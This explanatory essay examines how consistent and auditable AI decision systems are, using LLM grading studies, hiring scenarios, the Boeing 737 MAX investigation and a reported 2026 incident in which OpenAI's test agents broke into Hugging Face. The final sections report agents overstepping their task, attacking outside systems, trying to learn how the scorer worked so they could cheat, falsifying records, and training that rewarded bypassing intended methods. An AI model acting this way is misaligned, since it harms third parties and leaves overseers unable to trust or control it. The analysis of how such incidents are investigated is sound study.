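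The inconsistency hardly affected the overall results. Gemini's verdicts were used to rank ten models, and the same ones came out in the top three or top five on every run. A company that looked only at the average quality of its hires might likewise never notice that its model was inconsistent, because the whole effect would fall on applicants near the cut-off.

Changing the judge made more difference than asking the same judge again. Ayyagari drew up 15 expectations about which of two models would do better. Gemini's verdicts supported 12 of them on every run, but only 8 were supported by every judge that tested them. As in the Miami court, the result depended on who was deciding. The study used a single cloud service and did not establish why the verdicts changed, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

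In another experiment, reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev marked a set of chemistry answers five times. With one way of asking the question, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, all on answers to which the model gave an average pass probability between 40% and 60%. Variation in a system like this is a useful warning, so the haulage company could run each CV several times and pass any with mixed results to a person.

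The company might prefer to ask the model several times and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 verdicts on each question and found that 14% of them flipped on average. It estimates that a test with 100 questions would contain about 14 incorrect results with one verdict per question, and about 5 with the majority of 11 verdicts. "Incorrect" here seems to mean different from the model's usual verdict, since 14 in 100 matches the flip rate.

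A majority vote over repeated runs brings each decision closer to what the model usually does, which is an improvement only if the model is usually right about similar cases. If a model wrongly rejects a good applicant in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs would reject her about 75% of the time. If it wrongly rejects her in only 40% of runs, the vote would reduce her risk to about 25%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that large errors can remain when models repeat their judgments. Twelve models graded 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. Repetition made each model's scores steadier but not more accurate. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all twelve agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better.

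Two trained people who had marked the English essays differed in severity by only about 1% of the scale. Severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the eleven models, even after adjusting for the wider gap expected in a larger group. In this task, then, the human markers were more uniform than the models, which fits Hill's view that human opacity is more stable. The markers had been trained to use the same scale, though, which underwriters and asylum judges usually are not.

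Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time, but a company that knows about the error can subtract it. Sunkavalli found that comparing a model's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that this method can correct. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. The correction works only for the model version it was made for, because newer versions shifted the average score by as much as 133 points. A school might easily mistake such a shift for a change in its pupils.

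### When a change of wording changes the answer

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be hard to predict, because a slightly different question can get a different answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from chance variation by having a model judge each case four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. Disagreement between identical requests must be due to chance, so any further disagreement between the two sets must be due to the wording. Rewording changed the verdicts more than chance did, especially when the model had to give a rating instead of choosing between two answers.

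*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered the text of the cases themselves by changing punctuation or adding either social media fillers or small words typical of several varieties of English. The models that the researchers ran themselves always selected the most probable token, so any change in these models' verdicts must have come from the altered text. With a single kind of alteration, one GPT model changed about 2% of its verdicts, while a Llama model changed about 12% when the wording became informal.

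For an applicant, a consistent bias may be worse than chance. If the haulage company's model made its recommendation at random, she could apply again and might do better. But if it marks her down because of how people punctuate or speak where she grew up, every depot that uses the model will do the same, and rerunning it on her CV won't reveal the problem because the result will be the same each time.

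People are also sensitive to irrelevant details, including ones that are not in the file. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of 207,000 American immigration decisions in which applicants were less likely to get asylum on hot days. An auditor can test a model for this kind of sensitivity by rewording a CV in fifty ways and comparing the results. Finding the effect of the weather on judges took several years of court records, and the study still can't show which applicants lost because of the heat.

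### What a replay can prove

Determinism is most useful to someone who has to check a decision afterwards. Suppose a company's records show that its model rejected an applicant, and an auditor runs the stored model on the stored CV. If the system is deterministic and the answer is now "interview", somebody has changed the CV, the instructions, the software or the record. The auditor can't conclude this from one different answer if the system is stochastic, because its answers can vary even when nothing has been changed.

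Comparisons also take fewer runs with a deterministic model. To find out whether the regional manager's note influenced a stochastic model, the company had to run it hundreds of times with the note and hundreds of times without. With a deterministic model, one run of each version is enough because the same input always produces the same output.

But a single pair of runs can mislead the auditor if the model is sensitive to wording. Removing the note also shortens the text and changes what comes before the CV, and any edit might have changed the decision. The auditor should therefore also test some harmless edits, such as a different font name or an extra blank line. If removing the note changes the decision and twenty harmless edits do not, the note is the likely cause. If nine of the twenty also change it, the decision was sensitive to small edits in general, and the note explains much less.

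A company can get most of these benefits without a deterministic system. A program that chooses its words at random can repeat a decision exactly if it stores the random numbers it used and does its arithmetic in the same order. The service Sunkavalli used did not let customers set these numbers. One of the twelve models also became unavailable partway through the study, after which nobody could have reproduced its scores at any temperature. A contract that requires the supplier to keep the model, the settings and the random numbers may help an auditor more than setting the temperature to zero.

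Random variation also makes it easier to cheat. With the probabilities in the table, the model recommends an interview in about a quarter of runs at temperature 1. A manager who wants to interview a friend can run it five times and have a 75% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then file that answer and delete the others. The company should decide in advance how many times to run the model, and it should keep every result.

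Reaching the same decision every time does not make it right. If a deterministic system rejects a good applicant, it will reject her again on every replay, and an inexperienced auditor may mistake ten identical answers for ten pieces of evidence. If the answers varied, the auditor would at least have a warning that the case is close.

### One model at every employer

Consistency can do harm when many organisations rely on the same system. Suppose a good applicant applies to five companies. If each has its own manager, and each manager wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 2 in 1,000. If all five companies use the same model, which wrongly rejects only 20%, the chance is 200 in 1,000.

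The model is better on average, since a thousand good applicants would get 4,000 interviews from it and only 3,500 from the managers. But with the model, 200 of them would get none. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, because managers don't make mistakes independently. Many of them distrust gaps in a CV, and some groups of people have faced the same prejudice from managers everywhere.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary algorithms wrong people when they shut them out of a wide range of opportunities. Suppose a model rejects applicants for a reason unrelated to the job. If one company uses it, the company is being foolish, but Creel and Hellman think it does not ordinarily wrong the applicants it rejects, who can go elsewhere. But if the same model, or several models trained on the same data, controls access to many jobs, the rejected applicants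 are excluded from much of working life for no good reason.

Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each employer would otherwise use. For example, two depots each need a supervisor, and there are three applicants, two good and one bad. A model ranks them and puts the bad applicant first in 10% of cases, second in 30% and last in 60%. One depot takes the first name on the list and the other takes the second, so both get a good supervisor in 60% of cases.

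Now suppose each depot has its own manager, and the managers are slightly less accurate than the model. They rank the bad applicant first in 12% of cases, second in 30% and last in 58%. The first depot therefore avoids the bad applicant 88% of the time. The second manager then chooses between the bad applicant and the remaining good one. He chooses correctly whenever he ranks the bad applicant last and half the time when he ranks them second, which comes to 73% of cases. Both depots end up with a good supervisor in 0.88 × 0.73 = 64% of cases. This is more often than with the model, because the benefit of the second manager's separate judgment outweighs the managers' lower accuracy.

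A shared model also has an advantage. If an applicant can find out why it rejected her, she learns something about all five companies, and if the supplier corrects the fault behind the rejection, it disappears from all five at once. If five managers each had their own prejudice, each would have to be corrected separately. A faithful explanation of a model's decisions is therefore more useful when more organisations share the model.

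### Choosing by lot

Creel and Hellman suggest adding chance deliberately, so that a shared error doesn't lead every company to reject the same person. Suppose each of the five companies still rejects the applicants with the lowest scores, but draws lots among those near the cut-off, giving each a 50% chance of rejection. All five would then reject an applicant in that middle group only once in 32 times. The companies have to draw separately, because if the supplier drew once and sent everyone the result, all five would still reject the same applicants.

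Kahneman and colleagues accept lotteries for some purposes, such as allocating university courses or choosing whom to draft into the army. They object to the hidden lottery that decides which underwriter quotes a premium, because it distributes nothing and only adds uncertainty. They compare it to a company that works out the best price and then alters it at random before the client sees it. Their objection seems right when there is a best price, but it is less convincing when there are more suitable applicants than interviews and the scores can't separate them. A model that ranks 0.51 above 0.49 may already be choosing at random, though it makes the same choice at every company that uses it.

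When the scores contain some information, a company that draws lots will interview fewer good candidates on average. Suppose 40 applicants are near the cut-off for 20 interviews, and 60% of the upper half would make good supervisors but only 50% of the lower half. If the company interviews the upper half, it will see 12 good candidates on average. If it draws lots among all 40, it will see 11. The company may accept this loss to avoid always excluding the same people, but a good candidate who misses an interview as a result may think it unfair. A draw also doesn't help an applicant whom the model has wrongly placed far below the cut-off, and it may make the company less eager to find out why that happened.

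The result of a lottery is unusually easy to explain. The company can tell a losing applicant that she was one of 40 people in the draw and that 20 names came out before hers. This is a complete and faithful explanation of the last step, which is more than the manager could offer, but it gives no reason why she should have lost to the others. The company therefore has to justify the procedure, by showing that the 40 were too close to rank and that they all had the same chance. Some people will find a lottery disrespectful because they want an employer to judge them on their merits, while others may prefer it to being given an invented reason.

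### Trust after a mistake

People do not trust machines in the same way they trust each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the person, because they forgave its mistakes less readily than human ones.

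In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that many more people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. People seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a reason related to variation. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, they found that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. Suppose one forecaster is always wrong by 5, and another is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 the rest. Their average error is the same, but the steady forecaster has the lower mean squared error, 25 compared with 50. People who think as Dietvorst and Bharti describe would still pick the erratic one, because that forecaster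 might be exactly right.

This is a poor way to choose who sentences defendants, though it may be harmless when people are guessing exam results. It also means that public trust is weak evidence about which decision-maker deserves it. These experiments used simple statistical forecasts, and people may react differently to a language model that apologises and gives a plausible reason for its mistake.

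The qualities a decision-maker needs to deserve trust depend on what people are trusting it to do. A patient being screened for cancer needs the screening to be reliable for women like her. She doesn't need it to be deterministic, and people have always relied on doctors whose brains appear to be stochastic. A radiologist who works with the screening software also needs to be able to predict its behaviour. If she knows what kind of tumour it tends to miss, she can look harder for that kind. A system that is right slightly more often but fails in no recognisable pattern may leave her worse off. An auditor or a court needs to be able to repeat the decision, which requires good records and is easier if the system is deterministic.

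The haulage company could give applicants some grounds for trust by running each CV near the cut-off ten times and publishing how often the recommendation changed. It could also copy the insurance company and give the same CVs to two depot managers who don't consult each other, because nobody can tell whether the model's rate of change is high without knowing how often the managers disagree.

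## After an accident or a breach: finding out why

The haulage company can run a borderline CV ten times before it rejects anyone, but accident investigators arrive afterwards and have to rely on whatever evidence survives. A rejected applicant mostly wants to know whether the decision was fair, while investigators also need to know what to change to prevent another accident. Günther and Kasirzadeh use an air crash to argue that investigators cannot learn this from explanations based on beliefs and aims, and that machines should therefore meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

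### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, an Australian government record. Günther and Kasirzadeh wrongly date the crash to 2017. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* puts the death toll at 157.

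Both planes had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It did this when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high. Each plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified several design faults and described how Boeing corrected them:

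| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS. | MCAS uses both sensors. |
| If the pilots corrected the nose with a switch and released it, MCAS pushed down again five seconds later. | MCAS pushes only once until the angle returns to a low value. |
| Each push moved a surface on the tail by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose. |
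| The warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. | The warning works on every plane. |

An intentional-level explanation of the crash would be that MCAS "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This even predicts that MCAS would keep pushing. But Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that many different designs could have led to the same "belief". If the nose really had been too high, MCAS would have had the same "belief" and been right to act on it. An engineer therefore can't tell from this explanation what to change, but can from the fact that MCAS relied on one sensor.

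Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on 1 flight in 100,000. Software that uses one sensor will get a wrong reading that often. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, and the sensors fail independently, it will act on a wrong reading at most once in 10 billion flights. The improvement is much smaller if one mistake can affect both sensors, for example if the same workshop calibrates them both incorrectly.

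A full explanation of the Lion Air crash had to cover how people worked as well as the software's design. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, meaning things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions poor pilot training among them. A workshop had also miscalibrated the sensor during a repair.

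MCAS is also an easy case for Günther and Kasirzadeh, because engineers had written its rules and could read them. The main obstacle for outsiders was secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* cites a US House of Representatives committee, which found that a "culture of concealment" at Boeing had helped keep critical details from the regulator, airlines and pilots. Zerilli opposes routine demands for technical detail but accepts that it may be necessary after a malfunction. But anyone with the design documents could have noticed before the crash that MCAS relied on one sensor, which is a good reason to ask for such details in advance when a failure could kill people.

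### Does the argument extend to neural networks?

Günther and Kasirzadeh recognise that human behaviour sometimes needs a design-level explanation too. Some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities involuntarily, and their condition explains this better than any wish to insult someone. The crash alone therefore does not justify different standards for AI and humans, so Günther and Kasirzadeh add two steps to their argument.

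The first is that algorithms are often easier to specify than brains. If decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, which Zerilli and colleagues also accept, people can expect more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

The other step is that people are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, because they can design algorithms as they like but can't easily rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations could override, such as the loss of a breakthrough that only a powerful but opaque system could deliver.

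Both steps are harder to apply to a large neural network. Suppose the haulage company buys lorries that use a neural network and a single camera to detect obstacles and brake. One lorry brakes hard on an empty motorway, and a car runs into it. When investigators run the recorded film through the network, it signals the brakes again, but it doesn't once they edit out the shadow of a bridge. They could not run this test on a driver's brain, so the claim about feasibility seems right so far.

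The network's designers chose to use a single camera, to allow full braking force and to train the network on certain films. Each choice could help explain the accident and suggests a remedy, such as adding radar. But training, not a designer, produced the feature that responds to the shadow as if it were an obstacle. An engineer might learn no more about that feature from the weights than they would learn from a brain scan about why a driver braked. Fixing the feature is also less certain to work than changing a written rule. If engineers retrain the network on more shadows, it may become slower to brake for dark cars, so they have to test it again.

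The designers are still responsible for a feature they didn't choose, because they chose a method that creates features they can't foresee, and the company put the result on the road. However, those responsible can also be required to test more, let the driver override the brakes or compensate victims, none of which requires explaining the feature. The contrast with human drivers is also one of degree, since a company that trains its drivers badly is partly responsible for how they drive.

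### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a language model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps. About 700 agents took part. Most ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that the agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied what the agents had written as they worked. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.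 These findings differ from Fortune's (2026) account in July, which described the agents as just completing a task and suggested that they may not have considered it cheating.

METR traces the behaviour to tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means, which led agents to look for other ways to pass. The agents expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they aimed to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set the scorer up to reject such answers.

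An AI system classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

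OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In its technical report, it blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely give up and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

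OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training. It found cases in which a model was rewarded after bypassing the intended method, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. This trend fits the claim about rewards, but training a similar model without those rewards would be a stronger test. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work together through an official tool led them to improvise other ways of working together.

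These explanations complicate the lesson of the 737 MAX. The agents' false belief about the scorer is an intentional-level explanation of why they went looking for something else when they already had a way to cheat. But it doesn't show what to change, since agents that knew the truth might have cheated in the easier way. The rewards in training are a better guide to prevention.

### How far the evidence goes

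METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out what influenced their actions, so the classification shows which motives they expressed but not how much each one mattered.

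OpenAI set the investigation's limits and could remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR said nothing else important was removed without a note in the text. The causes in training were outside METR's remit. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. By comparison, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the 737 MAX.

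METR also could not question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task under different conditions. In early results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This is useful evidence about prevention, but OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the main model either, so the tests may have used a different one.

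### Investigating a person

Suppose a human security tester gets an impossible assignment and breaks into another company to complete it. Investigators can read his messages and interview him and his colleagues. Unlike the main model in METR's investigation, he can answer follow-up questions. But he may lie, refuse to answer or misremember, and there is no record of what he was thinking as he typed.

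A mechanic's answers may depend on what the investigation is for. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, states that its sole purpose is to improve safety and that it does not imply blame. The mechanic has more reason to be frank with safety investigators than with a prosecutor.

KNKT could not interview the Lion Air pilots, so it relied on evidence such as the flight and voice recorders, the pilots' training records and an earlier flight of the same plane. The recorders preserve what the pilots did and said, but not their unspoken thoughts. Investigators can give other pilots the same warnings in a simulator, but this shows how pilots tend to react, not why this captain acted as he did.

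The evidence about the mechanics' work was also incomplete. According to the FAA, KNKT confirmed that the standard test after fitting the sensor would have revealed the fault, but could not establish whether anyone had done the test properly. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that 31 pages were missing from that month's maintenance logs.

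Investigators can only ask the security tester, or guess, whether he would have broken in without his colleagues' encouragement. With an AI agent, they could test this by restoring the agent's record to the point just before it joined the breach and rerunning its next step many times, with and without the other agents' messages. The haulage company could rerun its model with and without the regional manager's note in the same way. Investigators would not need to repeat the whole breach, with hundreds of agents and another company's computers, but they would have to run the tests without access to real systems.

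| Subject of the investigation | What investigators could explain | What remained out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | How one false reading led to repeated pushes, and which rules to change | Little about the software itself |
| Lion Air pilots and mechanics | What the pilots did and said, and which test would have caught the fault | Unspoken thoughts, and whether anyone tested the sensor properly |
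| OpenAI's agents | The motives they wrote down, the conditions that made joining more likely, and similar behaviour that training had rewarded | How much each motive mattered and, for METR, the causes in training and a rerun of the main model |
| A human security tester | His stated motives, his answers to questions and his messages | A record of his thoughts, and what he would have done in other circumstances |

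Some of these gaps depend on what evidence people keep. Aircraft carry recorders because nobody could collect the same evidence after a crash. For an AI agent, the equivalent would include a copy of the model and the agent's full record, stored where the agent can't alter it. OpenAI had good reason to encrypt a model that had just helped to break into another company. Investigators could still run the model later in a secure setting if OpenAI allowed them to, because encryption doesn't destroy it.
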